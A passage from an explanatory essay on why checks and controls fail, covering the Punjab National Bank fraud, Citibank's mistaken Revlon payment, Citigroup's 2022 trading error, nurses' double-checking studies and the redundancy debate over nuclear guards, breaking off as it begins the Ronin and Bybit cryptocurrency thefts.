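In January 2018 Modi's firms asked the branch for another guarantee. Shetty had left by then, and officials asked for a 100% cash margin. The firms objected that they had not needed a margin in the past, according to ISAS. Branch records showed no such arrangement, according to the encyclopedia article *Punjab National Bank Scam*, and when officials looked further they found the earlier letters. Eight of these, worth ₹2.8 billion, were due for payment on January 25. PNB complained to the CBI before the end of the month.

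The branch discovered the fraud by chance, when a customer mentioned earlier dealings that were not in the ledger. They came up only because someone new, rather than Shetty, was handling the request. Job rotation, which moves employees to different posts on a schedule, is meant to create this situation deliberately. If PNB had moved Shetty after three years, his successor might have had the same conversation in 2013.

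Mandatory vacation would probably have been a weaker defense here than rotation. It works best against frauds that need constant attention, as Kerviel's did, but a customer who is part of the scheme can wait until his contact returns. Rotation replaces the contact permanently, and the customer can't wait that out because he needs new loans to repay the old ones as they come due. A drawback of rotation is that it teaches employees how several departments work, as Kerviel's earlier jobs had taught him.

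### The prosecutions in 2026

Modi has been in custody in London since his arrest in 2019. On July 6, 2026, The New Indian Express' *Nirav Modi loses final legal challenge in Europe* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that he had lost at the European Court of Human Rights and that Britain had begun the handover. Three weeks later, India's foreign ministry contradicted this, saying that British proceedings were still under way. *Nirav Modi Extradition to Follow UK Judicial Process* (2026), which covered the ministry's statement, also reported that he was still pursuing remedies at the European court. At the end of September he was still in jail and fighting extradition, according to Hindustan Times' *Fugitive diamantaire Nirav Modi loses legal battle as UK court clears sale* (2026).

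Belgium arrested Choksi in April 2025, and its top court rejected his final appeal that December. Raj reports that Choksi was still in a Belgian jail in September 2026.

The case in Mumbai is moving slowly. In October a court refused bail to Modi's aide Sandeep Mistry, citing alleged destruction of evidence and the risk that he would flee or tamper with witnesses (Deccan Chronicle, *Nirav Modi Aide Denied Bail In PNB Fraud Case*, 2026). The court has also recorded a statement from Modi's sister Purvi. Joshi reports that the CBI will decide whether to make her an "approver", an accused person pardoned in return for testifying.

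Shetty's denial that he profited is also still disputed. Joshi reports in *Mumbai* that in August the court let a case proceed against his wife over assets that allegedly exceed the couple's known income.

### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes the best-known figures on collusion at work. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. Almost half involved more than one perpetrator.

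| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. The durations complicate this explanation a little. If accomplices mainly helped to hide a fraud, group frauds should last longer, but the typical one lasted no longer than a fraud by one person, so the groups took money faster. Another possible explanation for the larger losses is that large thefts need more people.

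Many of the accomplices worked elsewhere. Other employees made up 48% of the answers about who else took part, vendors 29% and customers 11%. Colleagues therefore colluded in roughly a quarter of all the cases, and the accomplice was not necessarily the person meant to check the work.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, more than internal audit (15%), management review (13%) or account reconciliation (5%). Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

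ACFE surveyed its certified examiners online between July and September 2025, asking each to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, so the sample is not a random selection of frauds. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. For a case to count, the investigation had to be complete and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample therefore leaves out colluders whom nobody caught, which would make collusion look rarer than it is. Asking for the largest case has the opposite effect, because group frauds tend to be larger.

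The same survey compares organizations that had a given control with those that did not. ACFE puts job rotation and mandatory vacation in one category, so the figures can't show which matters more.

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with / without | Median duration with / without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
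| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 months |

These are correlations, and the control may not explain the whole difference. Organizations that rotate staff probably do other things well. Rotation or mandatory vacation was in place at 32% of victims with at least 100 employees but 8% of smaller ones, and the larger organizations were also more likely to have each of the other 17 controls in the survey. Employee support programs, which are not designed to detect fraud, were associated with a 36% lower median loss, slightly more than the 33% for hotlines. A control that catches many small frauds can also lower the median without making any large fraud smaller. The PNB case shows one way rotation can expose a fraud, but it is weak evidence of the size of the average effect.

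### Choosing a checker at random

Rotation breaks up a corrupt partnership after it has formed. A bank can also make one harder to form by having a computer pick the checker at random.

Suppose 50 employees are eligible to check a transaction, and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to collude. A randomly assigned checker is willing 1% of the time. A maker who can choose his checker needs only one willing person among the 50. The chance that none is willing is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so he has at least one possible partner about 39% of the time.

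The 39% figure applies only if the maker can identify a willing colleague without exposing himself. He may have to ask, and an honest colleague may report him. Suppose he asks people one by one, in no particular order, until someone agrees or reports him.

| Chance that an honest colleague reports him | Chance that he finds a partner first |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 39% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

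Even a 10% chance that an honest colleague will report him removes most of the maker's advantage from choosing his checker. If every honest colleague would report him, his first approach either succeeds or gets him reported, so he does no better than with a random checker. This argument for a hotline doesn't depend on ACFE's correlations. Real makers will do better than the table implies, because they can drop hints and start with the colleagues they know best. Someone who has spent seven years in one branch has had plenty of time to get to know his colleagues.

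Employees' willingness to collude may not be independent either. Suppose the same 1% average comes from one office in ten where 10% of employees would collude, while nobody in the other offices would. In that office, a maker who can choose a checker will almost certainly find a willing one, and even a randomly assigned checker from the same office would be willing 10% of the time. Assigning checkers from other offices would help in this case.

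Random assignment also fails if the maker can cancel a request and resubmit it until the system assigns it to a colleague who will collude. If one of 50 colleagues is willing, he would reach that colleague within 50 attempts about 64% of the time. The system therefore has to keep the first assignment when a request is resubmitted, or at least record each cancellation for someone else to review.

The method is strongest against frauds that need many approvals. The PNB fraud used 151 letters in 2017 alone, according to ISAS. With one corrupt checker in a pool of 50, honest colleagues would have received about 148 of them. A single branch is unlikely to have 50 people qualified to check such letters, though, and with only two checkers, the corrupt one would have received about half. PNB could have drawn its checkers from several branches, but the assignment would have given little protection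 while one employee could log in as another.

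## Citibank's 2020 Revlon payment and the evidence on double-checking

At Punjab National Bank, investigators say, one employee could act as two people by using a colleague's password. At Citibank, by contrast, three honest people reviewed a payment to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company, on August 11, 2020. They meant to send about $7.8 million in interest but mistakenly also sent $894 million of the bank's own money. After a trial, Judge Jesse Furman reconstructed the evening in a February 2021 opinion. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022) threw out his judgment but repeated his account of the facts almost word for word.

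### Entering the loan as repaid

In 2016 Revlon took out a seven-year loan of $1.8 billion. As the loan's administrative agent, Citibank collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020 five of the lenders, all managed by the firm Angelo Gordon, were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a newer one. In such an exchange, the borrower pays the departing lenders accrued interest but no principal, because the new loan replaces the old one. Revlon found it simpler to pay interest to all the lenders at once.

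Citibank ran the loan on a program called Flexcube. The easiest and perhaps only way to carry out the exchange was to enter the whole loan as paid off and then rebuild it without the departing lenders. This made Flexcube pay every lender interest. It would also send them their principal unless staff redirected the principal to a "wash account", an internal account for entries in which no cash moves.

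To make an ordinary interest payment, staff therefore had to suppress a second payment about 115 times its size. By default, Flexcube sent money out by wire, because Citibank nearly always wanted that. According to the bank's manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to override the default.

### Three people with one belief

Citibank called its approval procedure "six-eye" because it added a third person, the approver, to the maker and checker. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, but handled only Citibank's business. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

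All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough to keep the principal inside the bank. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary on the 2021 ruling, points out that the user had clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account. The mistake is easy to understand, because a field with that name gives a user little reason to look for the two others that also had to be set.

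The maker built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. and emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker reviewed it and told the approver the same thing, so both reviewers already had the expected answer when they were asked to check. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

When the checker went to release the payment, a warning appeared: "Funds will be sent out of the bank. Do you want to continue?" It gave no amount and did not distinguish interest from principal. He clicked "YES", which was the sensible answer because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. The interest payment would presumably have triggered the same warning even if the three fields had been right.

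The maker and checker had one more chance to catch the error that evening. Shortly before seven, the maker sent the checker screenshots for the file, and under "Amount Paid" they showed both $7.8 million and $894 million. The maker saw nothing wrong because he thought the $894 million was the transfer into the wash account.

### The next morning and the two years after

At about 9 a.m. the checker began a routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits, and he soon saw that the principal had gone to the lenders. The approver still believed that the fields had been set correctly. He told technical support that the boxes were "checked appropriately" and warned his team by email that the wash account did not work. He learned later that day that the software had followed the instructions the three of them had given it.

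Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., some twenty hours after the transfer. The timing was bad because Revlon was close to insolvency, its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, and many of the lenders were in a dispute with Revlon and Citibank over the loan's collateral. Those lenders had authorized a lawsuit against both companies, which was filed nineteen minutes before Citibank sent the first recall notices. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

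Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. Under New York law, people must normally return money they receive by mistake, but a creditor can keep a payment of what a debtor owes if the creditor has no notice of the mistake. On September 8, 2022, the appeals court held that this exception did not apply. The loan was not due for another three years, so the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment, and they had notice that something was wrong. Citibank's statements to them had mentioned only interest. One fund administrator wrote to the manager HPS, surprised by a full repayment that the statement did not show. None of the ten managers called Citibank or Revlon to ask about the payment.

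### What nurses' second checks catch

A single payment can show how three people make the same mistake, but not how often second checks fail. Hospitals are a better source of evidence on failure rates, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, and an observer can compare each dose with the patient's chart.

Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, did this at a children's hospital in Sydney. Their observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then looked for errors, meaning any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules. (The count left out doses given at the wrong time.)

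The hospital's written policy required a second nurse to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the calculation and the prepared drug for most medicines. The first nurse was not to tell her any of the details before or during the check, which is known as priming. The worry is that a nurse who has just heard what her colleague expects will tend to reach the same result.

The policy required a double-check for 3,563 doses. Of these, 36 (1%) received an independent check, 92.5% received a primed check, and 6.5% received an incomplete check or none. In the table, which compares error rates, an odds ratio below 1 means fewer errors with two nurses, after adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions.

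| Second check | Errors per 100 doses, two nurses | Errors per 100 doses, one nurse | Odds ratio for any error (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The result for doses that required a second check is weaker evidence against second checks than the nearly equal error rates suggest. Only 231 of those doses went without a full second check, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a 35% reduction in the odds of an error. Only 36 checks were independent, too few for Westbrook and colleagues to estimate how much independence reduces errors. They measured second checks as nurses actually perform them, which took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time per dose and cost the hospital about A$2.7 million a year.

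The result for optional checks is harder to explain. Nurses asked for a second check on about a quarter of the doses that did not require one, and those doses had fewer errors. Independence can't explain this, because only seven of these 416 checks were independent. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked most often, which suggests that nurses asked when they were unsure. A checker who knows that her colleague is unsure may look harder. Nurses who ask for help may also be more careful anyway, and the adjustment would not fully remove that difference.

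Almost nobody followed the policy, although it was clear. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's units, describes primed checking as "performative at best", a way to obtain the two signatures the rule required. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She will usually be correct, which is why the habit lasts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and also found practical obstacles, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available.

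### A trial of independent checks

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (March 2026) reports a randomized trial that measured what Westbrook and colleagues could not. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs in two-hour simulations. The researchers planted errors in the sets of medicines, and each pair gave some sets with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in random order.

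Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double-checks caught 77.7%. After adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with double-checking, which took about five extra minutes per set of medicines.

That is a real gain, but much smaller than two independent checks would give. Single nurses missed 33.7% of the errors and pairs missed 22.3%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, pairs would have missed about 11%. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence predicts 22.5%, almost exactly the observed rate. The match is this close partly by luck, because the comparison uses unadjusted rates and the formula assumes that the first checker works as well in a pair as alone.

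In the trial, nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Psychologists call this social loafing, a drop in individual effort when people work together. Double-checking had no significant effect for these nurses, whose raw detection rate was 67% with it and 73% without it. Experienced nurses' detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5% with double-checking.

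The early-career nurses come close to showing carelessness cancelling the benefit of a second check, which Swain and Guttmann had never found in their own field. The nurses knew they were in a simulation, though, and the difference between subgroups comes from one trial of 82 people, so it needs to be replicated before a hospital bases a policy on it.

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder and Watson found that pairs of nurses caught more planted errors when they double-checked, but still missed many. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and judged the evidence insufficient to show that two checkers are better than one. Only one of the three studies they rated as good linked double-checking to fewer errors. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent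 Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* disputes this reading. It counts two of those three studies as favorable and argues for using independent checks selectively.

Using second checks selectively fits the data better than abolishing them or requiring them everywhere. Zhao and colleagues also recommend reserving the requirement for higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and time to meet it. British researchers are preparing to test directly a reduction in routine double-checks on hospital wards. Their project, listed in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, is a feasibility study meant to prepare for a full randomized trial. A London ethics committee approved it in June 2026.

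### Sagan's argument against adding people

The nursing studies examine whether a second checker helps enough to justify the effort. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the stronger claim that adding people can make a system less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and described three ways the extra guards could backfire.

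The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component at once. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains it with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each added guard could be an insider working for the attackers. If each guard had a 1% chance of being an insider, a force of five would have about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty about an 18% chance.

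Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to act. It resembles the loafing in the 2026 nursing trial. Someone who sees that nobody else looks worried may also conclude that nothing is wrong. The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected by the backup. A manager who knows that three people review every payment may tolerate a procedure he would reject if only one person reviewed them.

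A US Air Force flight from Minot, North Dakota, on August 30, 2007, shows how shirking can spread along a chain of checkers. A B-52 was supposed to carry twelve cruise missiles with dummy warheads to Louisiana, but six of them had live nuclear warheads. The crew that took the missiles out of storage and the crew that towed them to the aircraft were both required to verify what the missiles carried, and neither did so properly. The bomber's navigator then inspected the missiles under only one wing, and those had dummy warheads. Each later crew had reason to think an earlier one had checked. A ground crew in Louisiana discovered the live warheads about 36 hours after the missiles left storage.

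Sagan had to assume the size of such effects, and Bunn (2004) showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* how much the results depend on those assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard working alone is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering it by 15% of its current value, and then by only 5% of its current value. The table applies the three rules to forces of one to six guards, counting a force as successful if at least one guard succeeds.

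| Guards | Each loses 15 points (Sagan) | Each loses 15% (Bunn) | Each loses 5% (Bunn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the force useless. Bunn thought his own rules more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and the people running them evidently don't believe that each guard's effectiveness falls to zero. He agreed that guards affect one another's performance, but objected that nobody knew how this effect varies with the size of the force. He proposed measuring it in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. He added that a larger force allows sites to require two people at every critical post, which defends against the insider Sagan worried about.

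Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of the three mechanisms. Common-mode error made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and worsened the common-mode problem. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. Because the simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that two of them can produce the result he feared under suitable parameter values, but not that those values describe real guard forces.

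The first three rows matter most for a small team of checkers. A second person is worthwhile under all three rules, but the rules differ on whether it is worth adding a third, as Citibank had done.

### Different people or different information

The usual reply to Sagan, and to the disappointing hospital results, is that second checks work when the checkers are independent. Independence can mean that different people do the checking or that they rely on different information. Citibank's checks were independent only in the first sense. Its three reviewers held different jobs, and the approver worked for a different company from the other two, but they all judged the same entries by the same mistaken rule, so each new reviewer added very little. Sagan's common-mode error doesn't quite describe this, because the extra reviewers shared an existing fault rather than introducing a new one.

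The checker found the mistake himself in about half an hour the next morning, after review by two additional people had failed to catch it the evening before. He had the same training and the same false belief, but he caught the mistake because he was now looking at records of money that had actually left the bank.

This supports the reply, with the qualification that a second source helps when the checker's existing belief can't easily explain it away. The screenshots on the evening of the payment also contained the crucial number, but it didn't help, because "Amount Paid" could mean an amount paid into the wash account. The cash records couldn't be read that way. The nurses in the 2026 trial checked separately, but they presumably read the same charts and labels, which may be one reason their misses overlapped so much.

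On the morning of August 12, some of the lenders had better information than Citibank did, because they could see a full repayment next to a statement that mentioned only interest. But they also held a loan worth less than a third of its face value, so they did not want the repayment to be an error. An outside party's information is useful to a bank only if the bank asks for it or the party has some reason to volunteer it.

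The check that caught Citibank's error came after the wires had gone out, when getting the money back depended on the lenders' goodwill and then on the courts. An earlier check was possible because Revlon had sent the money for the interest, about $7.8 million, at 4:54 p.m., before anyone approved the payment. If the final warning had shown the total about to leave the bank, the checker could have compared it with that amount without knowing anything about FRONT or FUND.

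## Citigroup's 2022 trading error and the overriding of warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell $58 million of shares, but clicked "OK" on a final warning that showed an order to sell about $196 billion. When Citibank, a sister company, mistakenly sent $894 million to Revlon's lenders in 2020, the final warning on the checker's screen gave no amount.

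Two British regulators fined the company a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) both trace the order from one control to the next.

### 711 warnings in one box

The trader wanted to hedge part of a client's deal by selling a basket of European shares. The order-entry system accepted the size either as a dollar value or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

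The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. This looked like a $58 million sale but was only the trader's own entry with a minus sign, so it didn't verify the order's value. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

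At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 messages, 18 of them visible at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 messages about hard blocks, which are limits a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft warnings, which a trader can dismiss. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the first without scrolling down.

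Most of the soft warnings concerned orders for single stocks that exceeded $50 million or 30% of the stock's average daily trading. The intended basket would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, so a trader who took in almost any of the $50 million warnings would have found the mistake. The one soft warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and it showed only a message that the total could not be found because of the missing price.

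Neither notice explains what the trader was thinking, so alert fatigue is an inference. The best evidence for it is from November 2020, when a trader on Delta One, the desk where the 2022 error happened, closed the same kind of pop-up and sent an order with unintended price limits. That trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that nobody in the region was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

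It is harder to explain why the trader accepted the final confirmation, which showed the number of orders and their total value of $196 billion. But by then the trader had seen the expected figure and dismissed hundreds of warnings.

### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard blocks cancelled them at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
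| The trading system refused them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Later controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled what was left | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before then, from 283 of the orders | – | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped more than half of the basket by value, but let through 291 orders worth $196 billion in total because each was under the limits. The trading system then rejected seven of them because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday.

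The trader had chosen an algorithm that sells in small pieces throughout the day, which probably limited the damage as much as any control did. While the algorithm was selling, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders. One of these controls halted trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised that control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

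Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. In 2022 the limit was $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the London basket, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have cancelled the entire order. London also had no hard block on orders that passed through the company's algorithms and were large compared with a stock's daily trading, although the company already had one for orders that went straight to exchanges. It added both controls in London 11 days after the error.

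### Who was watching

The company also had people watching orders in real time. The team responsible for the trader's desk was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year. At 8:48 that morning, eight minutes before the pop-up, the team handed its duties to another desk because of scheduled leave. That desk normally monitored orders from outside clients.

Within six seconds of the order reaching the trading system, the covering desk's screen received 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The desk escalated none of them. As European shares fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why, although the alerts on their own system showed that all the orders came from one desk and one trader.

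A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, which hid most of the order's value. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while looking at a separate risk system. The system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but it showed a fast-growing $800 million bet that they would fall. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. By then an index of European shares outside Britain had dropped just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

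As with the Revlon payment, a record of what had happened exposed the mistake. The monitors failed for different reasons. The covering desk had too many alerts, which it did not normally handle. The second team saw too few because of its filter. Filters are a common remedy for alert fatigue, but this one removed the evidence that the alerts were part of something very large. Staff at Société Générale had also dealt with alerts one by one without seeing the total.

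### How often doctors dismiss drug warnings

Hospitals have much better data than banks on how people respond to warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction warnings and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

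A doctor may override a warning because the patient has taken the combination of drugs safely for years, or because the doctor plans to monitor the patient, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. They approved of 63% to 100% of overrides for allergy warnings, 44% to 89% for dose warnings, and 0% to 95% for interaction warnings.

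The last range is too wide to be very useful. Two of the studies were in intensive care units and began within a month of each other in 2016, yet researchers judged none of the interaction overrides appropriate in one and 82% appropriate in the other. The result evidently depends on which overrides researchers examine and what they count as appropriate. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and Poly and colleagues report more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides in all five.

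Alert fatigue is even harder to measure. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a way to tell whether fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues point out that doctors might dismiss one type of warning because it is badly designed or because they underestimate the danger. Cutting the number of alerts would not fix that. They propose looking for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, and Citigroup could not have used it because it did not monitor whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

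### If most overrides are correct

A soft warning is useful only if people respond properly in the rare cases when it is right. Defenders of soft warnings can reasonably say that most overrides are correct, and hospital data often support this, but it does not show that a system that trusts experts to dismiss bad warnings is working.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* provides a rough test by comparing alerts with patients' medical records. Only 7.3% of the alerts were clinically appropriate, so a doctor who ignored every alert would have been right about 93% of the time. Doctors responded wrongly to 6% of all alerts, but almost two-thirds of those errors, or nearly 4% of all alerts, involved appropriate alerts. Doctors therefore mishandled about half of the appropriate alerts and only about 2% of the rest.

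The study attributes this pattern to habitual overriding. Its alerts did not interrupt the doctor, so the miss rate for pop-ups may differ. Still, a warning system can have a 94% rate of acceptable responses and fail about half the time it is needed.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described a case in which a warning failed in this way. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) recounts that a 16-year-old boy entered UCSF's children's hospital in July 2013 for a routine colonoscopy. A doctor ordered an antibiotic that the boy usually took. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), an input error changed the order from one 160-milligram pill to 38.5 pills. Despite the software's alerts, the doctor reconfirmed the order,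 a pharmacist processed it and a nurse gave the boy the pills. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reported that he had a seizure and stopped breathing but survived.

Alert fatigue was probably not the only cause. Wachter writes in *The Pharmacist*, from *The Digital Doctor*, that UCSF required a pharmacist to approve every order before it went from a doctor to a nurse. By the time the nurse saw the order, two professionals had approved it, which gave her a reason to trust a number that would otherwise have looked absurd.

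### Removing warnings

If useless warnings train people to ignore useful ones, removing the useless ones should help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a secondhand account of a large medical center where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. This is encouraging, but it does not show that staff caught more of the dangerous orders, because acceptance could have improved simply because the center deleted alerts that staff used to reject.

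Melissa Baysari of the University of Sydney led a five-year controlled study that looked directly at harm in five Australian hospitals, some of which switched on drug-interaction alerts while others did not. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, she said the alerts reduced neither clinically relevant interactions nor harm to patients. Hospitals probably lose little by leaving out these alerts, though the study didn't test warnings of a 38-fold overdose. Baysari had trouble finding hospitals willing to go without the alerts because everyone assumed they worked. She also objected that adding more alerts shifts blame from the organization to the clinician who misses one.

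### Choosing between warnings and hard limits

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compares three levels of alert at one hospital.

| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Share intercepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The comparison between hard blocks and soft warnings is imperfect because the levels covered different kinds of problem, and doctors might have corrected more of the worst prescriptions whatever the alert looked like. The warnings intercepted about 37,000 prescriptions, 11 times as many as the mandatory alerts, so they are clearly worth having for problems that call for judgment. The reminders, by contrast, accounted for more than 40% of all alerts and changed almost nothing.

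A hard block also stops legitimate work. Suppose a soft warning misses half of serious errors, each costing $48 million. Replacing it with a hard block then saves an average of $24 million per serious error. If having a supervisor lift a mistaken block costs $5,000 in delay and staff time, the change saves money unless it stops more than 4,800 legitimate orders for every serious error. A hard block on baskets above $100 million, the level of London's soft warning, might well stop more than that. New York's $4 billion limit was almost 70 times the London trader's intended trade, so it would presumably have stopped very few legitimate orders.

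Correct overrides are therefore a good reason not to set a hard limit close to normal practice, but a weak reason not to set one far outside it. According to Wachter's *How Technology Led a Hospital To Give a Patient 38 Times His Dosage* (2015), UCSF considered setting maximum doses when it installed its software and decided against it. Some patients at a teaching hospital have rare diseases and need unusual doses, but few are likely to need 38 times the usual dose, so UCSF could have set a generous limit and kept softer warnings below it.

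Hard limits also restrain people who mean harm, who can simply override a soft warning. The FCA noted that a limit on basket size would reduce the risk of deliberate abuse of the order system. A determined insider could still split a large order into several baskets, much as the 291 London orders each passed a limit on single stocks. A limit on a trader's daily total would be harder to get around.

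Anyone who can change a limit can get around it. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders at Citigroup changed a maximum-size control in another system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. The changes included 31 increases, and the traders did not know they needed approval.

A hard limit can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off a control that duplicated another, and a software bug disabled several more, including a check for duplicate orders. Four months later the system sent an exchange more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed first, because the disabled control could not raise an alert. Citigroup had tested the controls within each system but had never followed a test trade through all the systems. Such a test, using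 an implausibly large basket, could have revealed London's missing limit before May 2022.

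## The Ronin and Bybit cryptocurrency thefts

Citigroup's trader could release a mistaken order alone by dismissing the warnings. A company that holds cryptocurrency can prevent one person from acting alone by requiring several people to sign each transfer. The blockchain, the shared public ledger that carries out transfers, then rejects any transfer with too few signatures. Thieves nevertheless obtained enough valid signatures to take about $622 million from Ronin, a network built for a video game, in March 2022 and about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

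### Approval by k of n keys

A digital signature is made by software that combines a message with a private key, which is a long secret number. The message might be an instruction to pay 10 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to a certain address. Anyone can then confirm that someone with the key signed exactly that message, because changing a single character makes the signature invalid. In a multisignature arrangement, *n* people or machines each hold a key, and the blockchain accepts a transfer only if at least *k* of them have signed it. Raising *k* makes theft harder, but it also makes it more likely that absent signers or lost keys will prevent the company from making transfers.

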